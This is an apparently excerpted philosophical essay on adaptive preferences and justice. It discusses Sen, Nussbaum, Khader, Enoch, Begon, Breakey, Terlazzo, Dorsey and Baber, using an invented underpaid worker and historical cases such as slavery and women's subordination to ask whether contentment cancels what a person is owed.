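A satisfaction metric can also lead a government to help the wrong person. In an invented example, the underpaid worker has an outcome of 4 and an aspiration of 4, while a rich person has an outcome of 8 and an aspiration of 10. Satisfaction is again 10 − (aspiration − outcome), but now capped at 10, so getting more than one aspires to adds nothing. The government has 2 units to give to either the worker or the rich person.

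| Who gets the 2 units | Worker's satisfaction | Rich person's satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Worker | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Rich person | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A government that wants the most satisfaction will pay the rich person. It would do the same if it wanted to equalize satisfaction or give priority to the least satisfied, because the rich person has the lower score. Changing how we add up the scores does not help, since they contain no information about who has less.

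This is why Sen criticizes welfarism in general and not only utilitarianism, which is one version of it. Welfarists judge a state of affairs only by people's utility.

The example depends on the cap, because without it the worker would also gain 2 points and the government would have no reason to prefer either person. Real people probably do get some pleasure from receiving more than they expected, and better food might make the worker healthier and happier for years. A utilitarian who looked further ahead could therefore decide to help him, but the case for feeding him would then depend on how much he would enjoy it. Someone comparing capabilities would start with the fact that the worker has half as much as the rich person, and ask what each could do with 2 more units.

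### Nussbaum's women and her list

To compare capabilities, we need to know which ones matter. Sen has declined to draw up a fixed list, but Nussbaum offers one. Her list is part of a critique of what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that we should treat all existing preferences as equally good guides to political decisions.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes women she met or learned about in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She apparently thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. A group of women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh were malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before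 a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they did not consider their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they were much more discontented.

A satisfaction survey would be more misleading in some of these cases than in others. Vasanti knew that she was suffering, and an honest answer could have revealed it, though she may not have believed that her husband was violating a right. Jayamma resembles the underpaid worker, but her silence could reflect resignation more than satisfaction. The women in Andhra Pradesh are the clearest example of people whose own standard hid a deprivation. A survey might also have made the programme look harmful, since they became less satisfied as they learned what was wrong.

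Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason, or the ability to form and reflect on a plan for one's life; affiliation with others on terms of respect; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She thinks every citizen should have each of these up to a threshold, so a lot of one doesn't make up for the lack of another. For example, a government cannot answer Jayamma's complaint about unequal work by pointing to her many opportunities for play.

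Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledges that the list conflicts with long traditions of male power and, more controversially, with many women's preferences about their own lives. She says that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy.

### Who draws up the list?

A philosopher who lists things that the people concerned don't want may seem to be telling them how to live. Nussbaum replies that the political goal is capability, not actual functioning. A government should make sure that a woman can get an education, own property and leave a violent husband, but she may decide not to. Similarly, if the worker's employer pays him 8, he can still live on 4 and give the rest away.

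This answers part of the objection, because a list of what governments and employers should provide is less intrusive than a list of what women should want. But the list is not neutral. Nussbaum admits that her ideas of choice and practical reason are normative and emphasise a kind of critical reflection that many people do not practise. Someone who values obedience to a tradition more than reflection on it could reasonably say that the list favours another way of life.

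Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences makes this problem worse. As Robeyns describes it, people have adaptive preferences when they do not want items on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their desires. A defender of the list could too easily attribute any disagreement to one of these causes. To avoid this, we need independent evidence of the cause and some way for people to show that the list is wrong.

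An outsider's list of capabilities can ignore what people value, but Robeyns points out that adaptation can also affect a list people draw up themselves. A group that has learned low ambitions from the limits it has lived under may leave out a capability because its members think it is out of reach, even though some social changes would make it achievable. Jayamma's co-workers, for example, might never have voted to include equal access to skilled jobs.

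### Khader's definition and procedure

Khader tries to address this by seeking agreement on fewer things and by involving people in the inquiry. Under her definition, a preference is adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing. Robeyns explains that "basic" is important because people from different cultures are more likely to agree about hunger and violence than about the best kind of life. Khader accepts that the idea of flourishing will remain vague.

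The definition changes whether some of the test cases count as adaptive preferences. The fox's preference is not adaptive, because nobody needs grapes to flourish. The woman who underfeeds herself has a preference that conflicts with her basic flourishing, and it is probably adaptive if she has spent her life in a community that expects women to go hungry. Whether the worker's preference is adaptive depends on what 4 will buy. If it buys enough for basic flourishing, his preference isn't adaptive in Khader's sense, though he still gets only half of what his employer owes him.

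Khader's procedure is for practitioners, such as development workers, who suspect that a group has adaptive preferences. The practitioner first talks with the people concerned to find out how the preferences affect their basic flourishing. If good reasons for suspicion remain, the practitioner discusses them with the group, and together they look for a strategy for change. Robeyns sees a similar use of discussion in Ina Conradie's project with women in a South African township.

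Suppose a health worker notices that the woman who underfeeds herself is losing weight. He might do nothing if he relied on a satisfaction survey, or send more food, which her husband and sons could eat, if he relied on a list of capabilities. Under Khader's procedure, he would first ask her what happens at meals, what she thinks would happen if she ate more, and whether she would want her daughter to eat as she does. Her answers could change his mind about both the problem and the solution.

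They could also protect him from the mistakes Khader warns outsiders about. If her husband hits her when she takes a second helping, she doesn't need anyone to raise her self-esteem. Or she might be eating less to keep the goodwill of relatives who will look after her in old age, or to keep a religious fast that matters to her and does her no serious harm. Disabled people raise a related objection to outsiders who assume their lives must be bad.

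But deliberation has limits. The woman may want to please the health worker because he has money or influence, and her husband may be listening. People can also agree with a practitioner just because he is persistent. A development worker can talk with twenty women in a village, but a statistical office can't hold such a conversation with everyone in a country.

### Adaptation inside the capability approach

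Even a good list won't remove the problem, because people's choices among their opportunities may also be adaptive. Robeyns explains that a person can have a capability but believe it isn't available to her, or that she shouldn't use it. If we assume her preferences are not adaptive, we will treat her choice as an exercise of agency and not intervene. The distinction between capability and functioning, which protects people from paternalism, can then conceal the effects of deprivation. The woman who underfeeds herself might be such a case if the house has plenty of food and nobody would object to her eating it.

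Robeyns's evidence comes from Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the capability to continue in full-time education, past deprivation and experience of inequality strongly influenced whether they chose to do so. Burchardt concluded that this systematic connection between disadvantage and choice is an injustice. The finding is about groups, though, and some individuals who left school may have had good reasons.

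It may help to ask what a person has given up. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), which discusses young people who had rejected higher education, distinguishes adaptation in the means of achieving wellbeing from adaptation in its ends. A school-leaver who wants interesting work and chooses an apprenticeship over university may have adapted only the means. One who no longer thinks that people like him could have interesting work has lost more, even if both give the same survey answer about whether they wanted to go to university.

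Robeyns suggests checking large datasets for systematic differences in aspirations by class, caste or gender. She adds that this may identify adaptation without showing how to remove its effects from the data. One practical response is to record functionings as well as capabilities. If the women of a village have access to enough food but are malnourished, researchers should find out why before concluding that the women chose this.

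None of these measures shows what one person owes another. A woman who is hungry because of a drought is deprived, though perhaps nobody has wronged her. If a charity gives the underpaid worker 4 a week, he will have 8 to live on and the capabilities that go with it. He would no longer count as deprived in a survey of capabilities, but his employer would still owe him 4.

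## The injustice view: shaping a victim's wants does not settle the victim's claim

The underpaid worker's employer might say that nobody needs to pay a debt if the creditor doesn't mind going unpaid. Defenders of American slavery made a similar excuse for a far worse wrong. One of them, the Virginian George Fitzhugh, claimed in 1857 that the enslaved people of the South were the happiest people in the world. There are good factual grounds for doubting this, including the testimony of enslaved people who hid their discontent from masters and visitors. But a factual reply isn't enough, because some enslaved people may have been sincerely content, and if discontent were the only thing wrong with slavery, nobody would have wronged them.

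On the injustice view, a master wrongs a person by enslaving him, and he cannot put this right by changing what the person wants.

### How masters produced contentment

Frederick Douglass described contentment as something slaveholders worked to produce. In his 1845 autobiography, he wrote that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". When a slaveholder's wife began teaching him to read, her husband stopped the lessons because he thought reading would make the boy unhappy and unfit to be a slave. Douglass learned anyway and found that the man was partly right. Reading gave him arguments against slavery but no way out of it, and he sometimes envied other enslaved people their ignorance.

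Slaveholders also gave enslaved people holidays between Christmas and New Year's Day and encouraged them to spend the time drunk. Douglass thought they did this to disgust enslaved people with freedom by letting them experience only its abuse. In 1855 he added that a man with a bad master wishes for a good one, while a man with a good master wishes to be his own master. If so, milder treatment could leave people less satisfied, because they would begin to want their freedom.

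Douglass knew these methods first-hand, though he could not know how often they worked. Where they worked, slavery had produced the enslaved person's contentment, so that contentment could hardly count in slavery's defence.

### Mill on willing obedience

Mill, in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), made a similar argument about wives. Most masters rely on fear, he wrote, but men want women to obey willingly, so they use education to shape women's minds. Girls learn from an early age that a good woman submits and lives for others. They also learn that they can get most of what they want only through a man.

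Mill expected the objection that women accept their position and don't complain. He pointed out that many did complain, in books and in petitions for the vote. He also thought that people under a long-established power usually complain about its abuse before they complain about the power itself. A wife with a violent husband also had a reason not to complain, since she would probably have to go on living with him afterwards.

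He also asked why men needed to close other occupations to women if women naturally preferred marriage. People don't usually need laws to make them do what they already want. Such laws are useful evidence about whether the preference is sincere, but this evidence is missing when the training has worked so well that the laws are no longer necessary.

According to Liberty Fund's *J.S. Mill on the wife as the “actual bondservant of her husband”*, Mill questioned whether both partners had properly consented to the marriage contract. Enoch therefore finds it disturbing that ten years earlier, Mill seemed to treat Mormon women's voluntary participation in polygamy as settling the matter. Enoch also suggests, more charitably, that Mill may have meant that ordinary Christian marriages were not much better, since he says in the same passage that custom teaches women to think marriage "the one thing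 needful".

### Berlin corrects his definition of freedom

Berlin (1959), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, started from the ordinary idea that a person is free to the degree that nobody interferes with what he does. He first described political liberty as the area within which a man can do what he wants. This definition awkwardly implies that a jailer could make a prisoner who wants to leave free by getting him to want to stay in his cell.

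Berlin corrected the mistake in 1969, in his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty*. He now held that freedom requires the absence of obstacles to possible choices as well as actual ones. He compared it to having doors open, whether or not one wants to walk through them.

The mistake also mattered in politics. EBSCO's *Four Essays on Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* explains that a government can get rid of dissidents and demonstrations by eliminating people's desire for liberty, a solution that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union shared.

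With Berlin's correction, a person's freedom no longer depends on what she happens to want. The injustice view similarly corrects the idea of redress, so that whether a wrongdoer has given his victim her due doesn't depend on whether she still wants it. But one of Berlin's open doors is valuable even when nobody had a duty to open it, so to identify an injustice we also need to know who owes what to whom.

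### Hill's deferential wife

The philosopher Thomas Hill imagined a contented wife whom nobody confines. In a passage that *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes, she buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites his guests, and willingly moves to a new city for his job. She does not do this in exchange for favours from him. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

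Philosophers disagree about whether the wife is autonomous. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, and Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems to do so. Uma Narayan, who wants to limit state interference, would accept a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious impairment or outright coercion. But Susan Babbitt thinks the idea of autonomy cannot apply to a self like the wife's, because habitual servility defines the wife's sense of who she is.

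Hill argued in his 1973 essay *Servility and Self-Respect* that the wife fails to understand or properly value her moral rights. If a woman knows that she has an equal say in where the family lives and lets her husband decide, she does him a favour. The wife in Hill's example does not think she has an equal say. She may cheerfully agree to every decision, but she has not released her husband from a duty to treat her as an equal, because she doesn't know he has that duty.

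### Why consent has force

Enoch explains why a wrong can weaken a victim's agreement to it. He begins by noting that consent can turn a theft into a gift, a phrase he takes from Heidi Hurd. But someone who hands her wallet to a robber, however enthusiastically, has not given him the right to keep it. A theory of consent should explain both cases.

Enoch argues that consent matters because autonomy is valuable. Other things being equal, a life is better if the person living it is to a considerable extent its author. She could hardly be its author if her agreement or refusal made no difference to what others may do with her body or property. Enoch concedes that this explanation does not go very deep, since the value of autonomy is close to the value of consent.

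He distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A person has *sovereignty* over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has *nonalienation* if her own values and deep commitments determine it. A person can have one without the other. For example, if the state stops a weak-willed smoker from buying cigarettes, it may bring his life closer to his own values, but it also overrides his choice.

### When an injustice shapes the preference

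Enoch thinks that adaptive preferences are often irrational in one respect. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. Likewise, the fox may feel better if he stops wanting the grapes, but this is no reason to think them less desirable. Enoch does not conclude that such preferences lack autonomy. Adapting can be sensible overall, and he is confident that it sometimes helps people survive oppression.

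He also rejects the idea that a preference is autonomous as long as it fits with the person's other desires. The woman who underfeeds herself may fully endorse her preference and have no desire that conflicts with it. By that standard, she would become more autonomous as her oppression became more complete.

We also can't tell whether a preference is a woman's own just by looking at what she prefers. A woman might give up food for her husband out of love, in a society where nobody expected it of her, and the choice could be her own. If somebody used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the good ones would still not be fully that person's own.

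Enoch therefore looks at the preference's history. Every preference has causes outside the person, so he needs to say which causes matter, and he thinks the answer has to be moral. In his view, a preference lacks some of the value of autonomy if an injustice to the person shaped it in the right way, even if she endorses the preference. When she acts on it, the people who wronged her are helping to direct her life through her own wants.

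Enoch illustrates this by altering the fable of the fox and the grapes. Suppose the fox was entitled to the grapes and could have reached them, but Aesop took them away because he needed a story. If the fox then came to prefer going without, his preference would lack autonomy in Enoch's sense. In the original fable nobody wronged the fox, so his preference may be irrational, but it does not lack autonomy in this sense. Enoch would treat the two foxes differently even if both had adapted through the same psychological process, the one Elster describes.

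Rosa Terlazzo proposed a similar account in 2016, and Enoch says he is following in her footsteps. Both apply a moral standard to how a preference came about, and neither rules out a preference because of its content. But Terlazzo asks whether the person had valuable alternatives, including ones she could realistically see herself choosing, while Enoch asks whether an injustice was among the causes. If a drought that was nobody's fault left a woman with no good options, Terlazzo's test could count against her preferences, but Enoch's would not.

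### The kidnapped pianist

An injustice can help cause a preference without making it any less the person's own. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and kept for years in a room with little but a piano. He comes to love playing and still loves it after his release. Without the kidnapping he might never have touched a piano, but his love of music still seems fully his.

Enoch's explanation is that the injustice of the kidnapping is incidental to how the victim came to like the piano. On his account, the shaping of a preference must be sensitive to the injustice of the circumstances. He admits that this doesn't make everything clear, and he relies partly on our ability to recognise the odd cases when we see them.

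The invented worker shows why a condition like this is needed. Suppose he takes up chess because it's all he can afford on a wage of 4. His love of chess resembles the love of the piano, and there's no reason to discount it. His belief that a man like him shouldn't expect 8 is more plausibly a preference shaped by injustice.

However, the condition may exclude too much if applied strictly. The worker might have lowered his aspiration in the same way if his pay had been low for an innocent reason, such as a bad harvest. If so, he adapted to the low pay and not to its injustice, but it would be odd if this made his contentment fully autonomous. Enoch needs a less demanding condition that still excludes the pianist, and he has not supplied one.

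The loss of autonomy also comes in degrees. It is greater when the injustice is more serious and when it played a larger part in forming the preference. Enoch uses this to answer the objection that, on a broad theory of injustice, very few of our preferences are autonomous. He replies that many may be less than fully autonomous, which is sad but not implausible.

On Enoch's account, we have to know what counts as an injustice before we can judge a preference. He thinks we can usually rely on clear cases of injustice without a complete theory, but turning his account into a policy test would be much harder.

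### How a preference can become one's own

People would be trapped by their past if a preference with an unjust origin could never become autonomous. Enoch holds that a person can make such a preference her own by endorsing it later. He suggests that she may have to understand what was wrong with its origin before endorsing it. Her reasons for endorsing it should also not come from the same injustice, or she would only be repeating what she learned from it.

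The wife in Hill's example might learn about her rights, live alone for a few years, and then decide that she likes arranging her life around someone else's career. If she returned to her husband for that reason, it would be much harder to say that her preference was not her own. Saying "yes, this is who I am" would not be enough if she still thought her interests counted for less than his.

Enoch doesn't claim to have a full theory of this. Whether the preference is good for the person is a separate question, and Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the answer may depend on when we ask.

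### Enoch's caution about intervention

Enoch concludes that if an injustice shaped someone's choice, our usual reason to respect that choice as an expression of her own values becomes weaker and may disappear. He calls this conclusion dangerous, and supports it by asking whether you would have as strong a reason to help a friend with an ill-conceived project if other people's injustices to him had led him to want it.

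But a weaker objection to interfering is not a reason to interfere. A government might make things worse, and officials will often not know how a choice came about. Society may need to protect even some nonautonomous choices to protect the rest, and groups that disagree about justice may need to compromise to live together. A woman who becomes a man's third wife also has sovereignty, and officials who stopped the marriage would take away her last word on it, whatever they thought of her reasons.

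If she is only choosing the best of several bad options, Enoch thinks taking that option away would add insult to injury. Her choice still doesn't justify the lack of better ones. She consents to this marriage over staying single in her community, but not to having only those two options. Enoch adds that the state may have failed her before she made any choice, by not ensuring she had an adequate range of options.

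He also denies that he is blaming or insulting her. The fault lies in the situation and perhaps in the people who put her there.

### From consent to claims

Enoch is writing about autonomy and consent, and he does not give a theory of when a debt ends. But his account can support part of an argument about the underpaid worker. The argument below is a reconstruction, and only step 5 relies on Enoch:

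1. The employer owes the worker 8 and has paid him 4, so the worker has a claim to another 4.
2. A claim ends only when the other person meets it or its holder validly waives it.
3. Reshaping leaves the worker's wage at 4, so it does not meet the claim.
4. Becoming content is not the same as waiving a claim.
5. If the employer's wrong led the worker to waive his claim, the waiver lacks full force.
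6. Reshaping therefore does not end the claim by itself, and a waiver that results from it may not end the claim either.

Step 2 is a simplification, because legal claims can expire or become impossible to meet. But these exceptions do not help the employer, since neither depends on whether the worker is content.

An ordinary loan illustrates step 4. Suppose a woman lends a friend £100, has a wonderful year, and never thinks about the money. Her friend still owes her £100. Another lender might write off a loan while feeling bitter about it, and then the borrower owes nothing. A person's contentment therefore doesn't determine whether she has waived a claim. To waive it, she has to do something that releases the other person.

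The employer could reply that the worker silently released him by coming to work every day without complaint. Silence can express agreement, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks. But people at the meeting know what their silence will mean, and they can easily speak up. The worker may not know that he has a claim to 8, or may fear losing his job if he mentions it.

Step 5 matters only if the worker says, "Keep the money." Enoch discusses a similar case in which someone lies to the musical teenager about her prospects, she gives up music, and she then lets you take her instruments. He says that her consent may not have its full force, whether or not you told the lie. If you did not, you may have no way of knowing that anything is wrong.

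It is less clear what follows when a waiver has only part of its usual force, because autonomy comes in degrees but the employer either still owes the 4 or doesn't. One could set a threshold, though any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. More practically, the employer should pay first. If the worker understands what he was due, has the money, and still wants to give it back, there is much less reason to doubt him. This also puts the burden on the wrongdoer, who should not profit from the doubt he created.

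Only step 5 of the argument depends on a theory of autonomy. Even if Narayan is right that the choices of normal, uncoerced adults are autonomous, the employer still owes the contented worker 4, because the worker has not chosen to give it up.

### Forgiveness, therapy and lost interests

Some victims sincerely forgive the people who wronged them. "Forgive" can be misleading here, because forgiving a debt cancels it, while forgiving a person usually means no longer resenting him. The worker can stop resenting his employer and still ask for the money.

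If he also forgives the debt, freely and with full understanding, the claim ends. The injustice view has to allow this, because otherwise victims of injustice would have less power than other people to give away what belongs to them, which would be a further wrong. Enoch's account allows it, since a person can make even a preference with an unjust origin her own.

A person's wants can also change by fair means. A therapist may help the worker to stop brooding, or a friend may persuade him that he has been overvaluing money. If neither deceives or pressures him, nothing seems wrong with his new attitude. But the employer still owes him 4, just as if the worker had cheered up after a holiday. The fairness of the therapy matters only if the worker later waives the claim, because it then gives us some reason to accept the waiver. We would have less reason to accept it if the employer had paid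 for the therapy in the hope of keeping the wages.

An argument could also show that there was never a debt. If the friend reads the contract and finds that it promised a wage of 4, and nothing else entitles the worker to more, then step 1 is false. The worker has then learned something about what the employer owes him, rather than merely coming to want less.

A more serious objection comes from the theory that rights exist to protect interests. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz hold that a person has a right when some interest of hers is important enough to put others under a duty. If the worker no longer has any interest in the money, it is unclear what her right to it would protect.

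The most direct reply is that he can have an interest in something without wanting it. Another 4 would still buy him food and medical care, and he could still decide how to spend it. The objection would be stronger on a theory that equated his interests with his current wants. But that is a poor theory of what rights protect, because under it the employer could cancel the debt by underpaying him until he stopped minding.

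Enoch asks whether we have any reason to fetch the grapes for a fox who no longer wants them, if we could do it easily. He thinks we no longer have a reason based on the fox's preference, though we may have others, since the fox might still enjoy the grapes. In the altered fable we have a further reason, because the grapes belong to the fox. Aesop should offer them back, and the fox may refuse.

Some interests do disappear. Suppose a city wrongly excludes a man from its amateur football league, and by the time it changes the rule, he is too old to play. A place on a team would now be useless to him, so the city can't give him what it originally owed, though it may still owe him an apology or compensation. The injustice view should therefore allow later changes in a person's life to affect the form of redress.

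### Begon: two things a preference can be wrong about

Step 1 has a harder problem when what people are owed depends partly on what they want. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, the philosopher Jessica Begon discusses Ronald Dworkin's theory that the state should help people with disadvantages they would have thought serious enough to insure against. On this theory, the state should help a particular person only if she considers herself disadvantaged. Someone who has learned not to mind a disadvantage might then have no claim to begin with.

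The worker's claim to his wage doesn't depend on a theory like this, and neither does an enslaved person's claim to be free. But claims to public services may often depend on one. Begon therefore asks which preferences should count when we decide what people are entitled to. She argues that writers have used "adaptive preference" for two different things.

A *well-being adaptive preference* is a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it. Building on Colburn's idea of covert influence, Begon takes these to be preferences whose real causes have to stay hidden from the person, and she thinks nearly everyone has some. A *justice adaptive preference* is a poor guide to what others owe the person. It can be perfectly rational, and the person may understand exactly why she has it.

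A preference can belong to either category or to both, as Begon's examples show:

| Example | Good guide to what is good for the person? | Shows that the person has what justice requires? |
|---|---|---|
| A deaf person prefers a life without music, for reasons hidden from her | No | Not a question of justice, if she has access to other aesthetic experiences |
| A woman gives up science because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her, and would reject his views | No | No |
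| A disabled person shut out of good jobs by biased employers consciously decides that hobbies matter more | Possibly, while the bias lasts | No |
| A disabled person avoids universities that don't accommodate him, but would like an accessible one | Yes, as things are | No |
| A woman accepts the sexist teacher's view and agrees that science is not for women | Possibly, given her other beliefs | No |

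The person who decides that hobbies matter more has done what Elster calls character planning. Begon says Elster's contrast is misleading here, because a conscious change can still lack autonomy if the person had no acceptable alternative. This applies to the worker who trained himself to be content. His new attitude may be a sensible guide to living on 4, but it isn't evidence that 4 is fair.

Begon and Enoch disagree about the person who avoids inaccessible universities. Begon says that the person's circumstances prevent his choice from being autonomous. Enoch thinks that choosing the best of several bad options can still express some autonomy, and he would not call the preference adaptive. In practice, both would leave the choice alone and change the options, and neither would treat the choice as proof that the options were fair.

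Better options may not be enough for someone who has come to believe that education is "not for people like me". Begon thinks such a person also needs to see why education might be valuable and to see herself as someone who could pursue it. This will probably require discussion with the people affected, as in Khader's procedure.

Begon's distinction is especially useful in the case of a disabled person who rates her life highly. We can believe what she says about her own wellbeing without concluding that she has everything others owe her. Begon also recommends describing entitlements in fairly general terms, so that people are entitled to mobility, for example, rather than to walking. A wheelchair user who says she has no need to walk is then not rejecting anything she is entitled to. But if she also says she doesn't mind the steps at the polling station, because politics is not for people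 like her, officials can't conclude that they don't owe her a ramp.

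## The defence of adaptation: contentment is a gain, and outsiders judge it badly

If nobody will ever pay the underpaid worker the other 4, he is better off not longing for it. Philosophers who defend adaptive preferences start from thoughts like this. Most claim that fitting your wants to your circumstances can be sensible, and even admirable, and that outsiders who criticise other people's contentment often misunderstand what those people want. They don't claim that deprivation is harmless or that employers may underpay people.

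### Why wanting less can be wise

Breakey draws on the Stoics and the Epicureans, the two main schools of ethics in the Hellenistic period. Both thought that happiness is closely tied to having wants that the world will satisfy, and he takes from them four reasons for giving up wants that it won't. People who pursue what they cannot get end up disappointed. Even before they fail, they feel anxious because they can't control the outcome. Some wants are unpleasant to have, like an itch. And hopeless wants take time and effort that a person could put into other wants.

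The Stoics cared about control as well as comfort. Epictetus warned that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master. By this reasoning, a worker whose happiness depends on money his employer can withhold gives the employer another kind of power over him. He takes that power back when he stops wanting the money, which is a real gain for him even though the employer still has the money.

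One worry is that people who adapt will lead small, mediocre lives. Breakey replies that the Stoics still pursued difficult projects, but found their satisfaction in acting well, which luck could not take from them, rather than in succeeding. The worker could therefore be content on a wage of 4 and still campaign for the 8 he is owed.

Breakey does not defend every way in which people come to terms with a bad situation. He distinguishes five, which the underpaid worker can illustrate:

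| Process | What the worker might think |
|---|---|
| Moral condemnation of the want | I want 8, but it is greedy to want it. |
| Resignation | I want 8, but what I want makes no difference to anyone. |
| Hellenistic adaptation | Wanting 8 only made me unhappy, and I no longer want it. |
| Sour grapes | I couldn't get 8, so higher pay must not be worth having. |
| Habitual disparagement | Whenever I think of higher pay, I feel scorn and think only of its drawbacks. |

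He defends only Hellenistic adaptation, in which a person loses a desire because it was making them unhappy. He thinks Elster's examples mostly involve habitual disparagement, which would explain why people quickly want the thing again once they can have it. Sen's and Nussbaum's examples mostly involve moral condemnation and resignation. Vasanti, for example, was resigned to her husband's violence but never came to like it.

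Elster exempts deliberate character planning from his criticism, but Breakey points out that deliberateness comes in degrees. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs, or tells himself to make the best of things, is doing some of what the Stoics did, with much less discipline. Breakey even counts changes that happen largely without reflection, as long as the person knows on some level that she isn't getting what she wants and has no reason to expect she will.

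That last condition matters a great deal when someone else controls what a person can expect. The worker has no reason to expect 8 because his employer refuses to pay it. It is then wise for him to adapt, but the employer made it so, and could make even lower expectations wise by cutting the wage again.

### Bruckner's test

Elster asks how a person acquired a preference. According to Breakey, Bruckner asks instead whether the person could autonomously keep it. In Bruckner's view, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she never actually reflects on it.

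Breakey uses an invented example to support shifting attention from the past to the present. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game. Anyone who stopped her from playing because of how she came to love it would harm her. Most people also want to be happy, so Breakey expects them to endorse most adaptations that make them happier.

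The test does exclude some preferences. Breakey cites Epictetus's remark about girls who learned from the age of fourteen that men valued them only for pleasure, and began to put all their hopes in their appearance. They were trying to be happy, but may have known little about other ways to be happy or how briefly this one would last. With better information, they might not have endorsed the preference.

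It is hard to say how much better the information has to be. If a moment's thought is enough, almost any settled preference will pass, including those of people who have never heard of an alternative. If the person has to know everything relevant about the lives she might have led, hardly anyone can say what she would endorse. Critics such as Enoch add that the endorsement should not come from the same injustice that produced the preference. Still, the test gives us a good reason not to dismiss a preference like Amy's merely because of its ugly history.

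### When the preference becomes good for the person

Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the person who has it. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change people so deeply that different things become good for them. Whether a preference is good for someone can then depend on the point in time from which we judge it.

Suppose a girl wants to be an engineer, but her family takes her out of school at fourteen to help on the farm. At fifty she knows the land, her closest friends are her neighbours, and she would hate to live anywhere else. The girl would have seen this as a bad preference to end up with. But it would be strange to tell the woman that she would be better off in an engineer's office, since she would no longer enjoy working there.

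People who try to help her by reviving an ambition she lost long ago may take away the good life she has without being able to give her the one she once wanted. But her family may still have wronged her at fourteen, even though she went on to make a good life.

### Is adaptation a red herring?

Dale Dorsey, another philosopher, doesn't say whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but he says that if they are, it isn't because the preferences are adaptive. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021), which answers this sceptical challenge, describes it as resting on the thought that some other consideration explains what is wrong with a bad adaptive preference.

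A second worker's employer also owes him 8 and pays him 4, but this worker has never cared about money and would have been content with 4 in any circumstances. He has no adaptive preference, yet his employer owes him just as much as the first worker's does. The teenager who came to prefer philosophy to music has adapted, and nobody needs to do anything about it. So adaptation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a contented person to have an unmet claim.

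*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptive preferences involve a mistake in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons that support their new preference. The worker might be an example. He once called a wage fair if it matched the value of the work. He now calls his wage of 4 fair, but by "fair" he means "what people like me usually get". He seems to have a good reason for his contentment only because the meaning of "fair" has changed.

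If people do reason in this way, Dorsey is wrong to think that adaptation never brings a fault of its own. But that fault is in the worker's reasoning, and correcting it would not give him any money. Dorsey's side seems stronger on what others owe.

Adaptation still matters to anyone who uses satisfaction scores. A few people who happen not to care about money will add some error to a survey, but they may be as common among the well paid as among the badly paid. Adaptation could produce a more damaging error, because the people with the least would also have learned to expect the least.

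### Baber: they wanted something better all along

Harriet Baber defends utilitarianism against the examples that Sen and Nussbaum use to attack it. In her view, the women in those examples have not come to prefer deprivation. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), she argues that the critics confuse preferring something with desiring it.

She uses "desire" to mean a felt craving that leaves a person frustrated if it isn't satisfied, and "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, given all the relevant information. A person can therefore have a preference without feeling anything, or even knowing they have it. Someone who has never heard of Sanskrit may prefer studying it to studying Spanish, because they would choose it if they knew about it.

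Baber applies the distinction to Jayamma, who carried bricks for low pay and did not complain. She ranks Jayamma's options from best to worst:

1. A better job, and no feelings of frustration.
2. Her present job, and no feelings of frustration.
3. Her present job, with feelings of frustration.

Jayamma cannot get the first, so she settles for the second, which is the best she can do. Nothing is wrong with her preferences. She has looked at how things go for women like her and concluded that protest is not worth the effort. But she would take a better job if somebody offered her one, so she would be better off with it, and a preference utilitarian has a reason to help her get it.

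Vasanti's ranking was similar. She most wanted a home without beatings, but she preferred a home with occasional beatings to living on the street. She believed, with good reason, that those last two were her only options. But her parents' family was willing to take her back, contrary to custom, and she went.

Baber treats the fox the same way. On her account, he stopped yearning for the grapes but his preferences never changed, since he would have jumped for the grapes whenever they came within reach. She compares him to a dieter who no longer craves bread and cheese but would happily eat them if they weren't fattening. The dieter is better off without the craving, but would be even better off if he could also have the cheese.

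Baber does not object to self-deception in itself. If rationality and autonomy matter only because they help people get what they prefer, then it is an empirical question whether deliberate self-training works better than self-deception, which takes less effort. But she insists that, other things being equal, it is better to improve a person's life than to adjust the person to it.

This defence of utilitarianism does not support satisfaction scores. Someone like Jayamma could give the same score to an option in the middle of her ranking as to one at the top, so the score misses her preference for the top one, which is the preference Baber thinks matters. Baber herself says that if wellbeing were only the satisfaction of felt desires, it would be just as good to extinguish them as to satisfy them.

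### Did the preferences change?

Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change under pressure. In 1973, bank robbers in Stockholm held several employees hostage in a vault, and the hostages became attached to their captors. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. She later explained that people's values and morals change in such a situation. Baber argues that Nussbaum's subjects, by contrast, took better options when they believed these were available.

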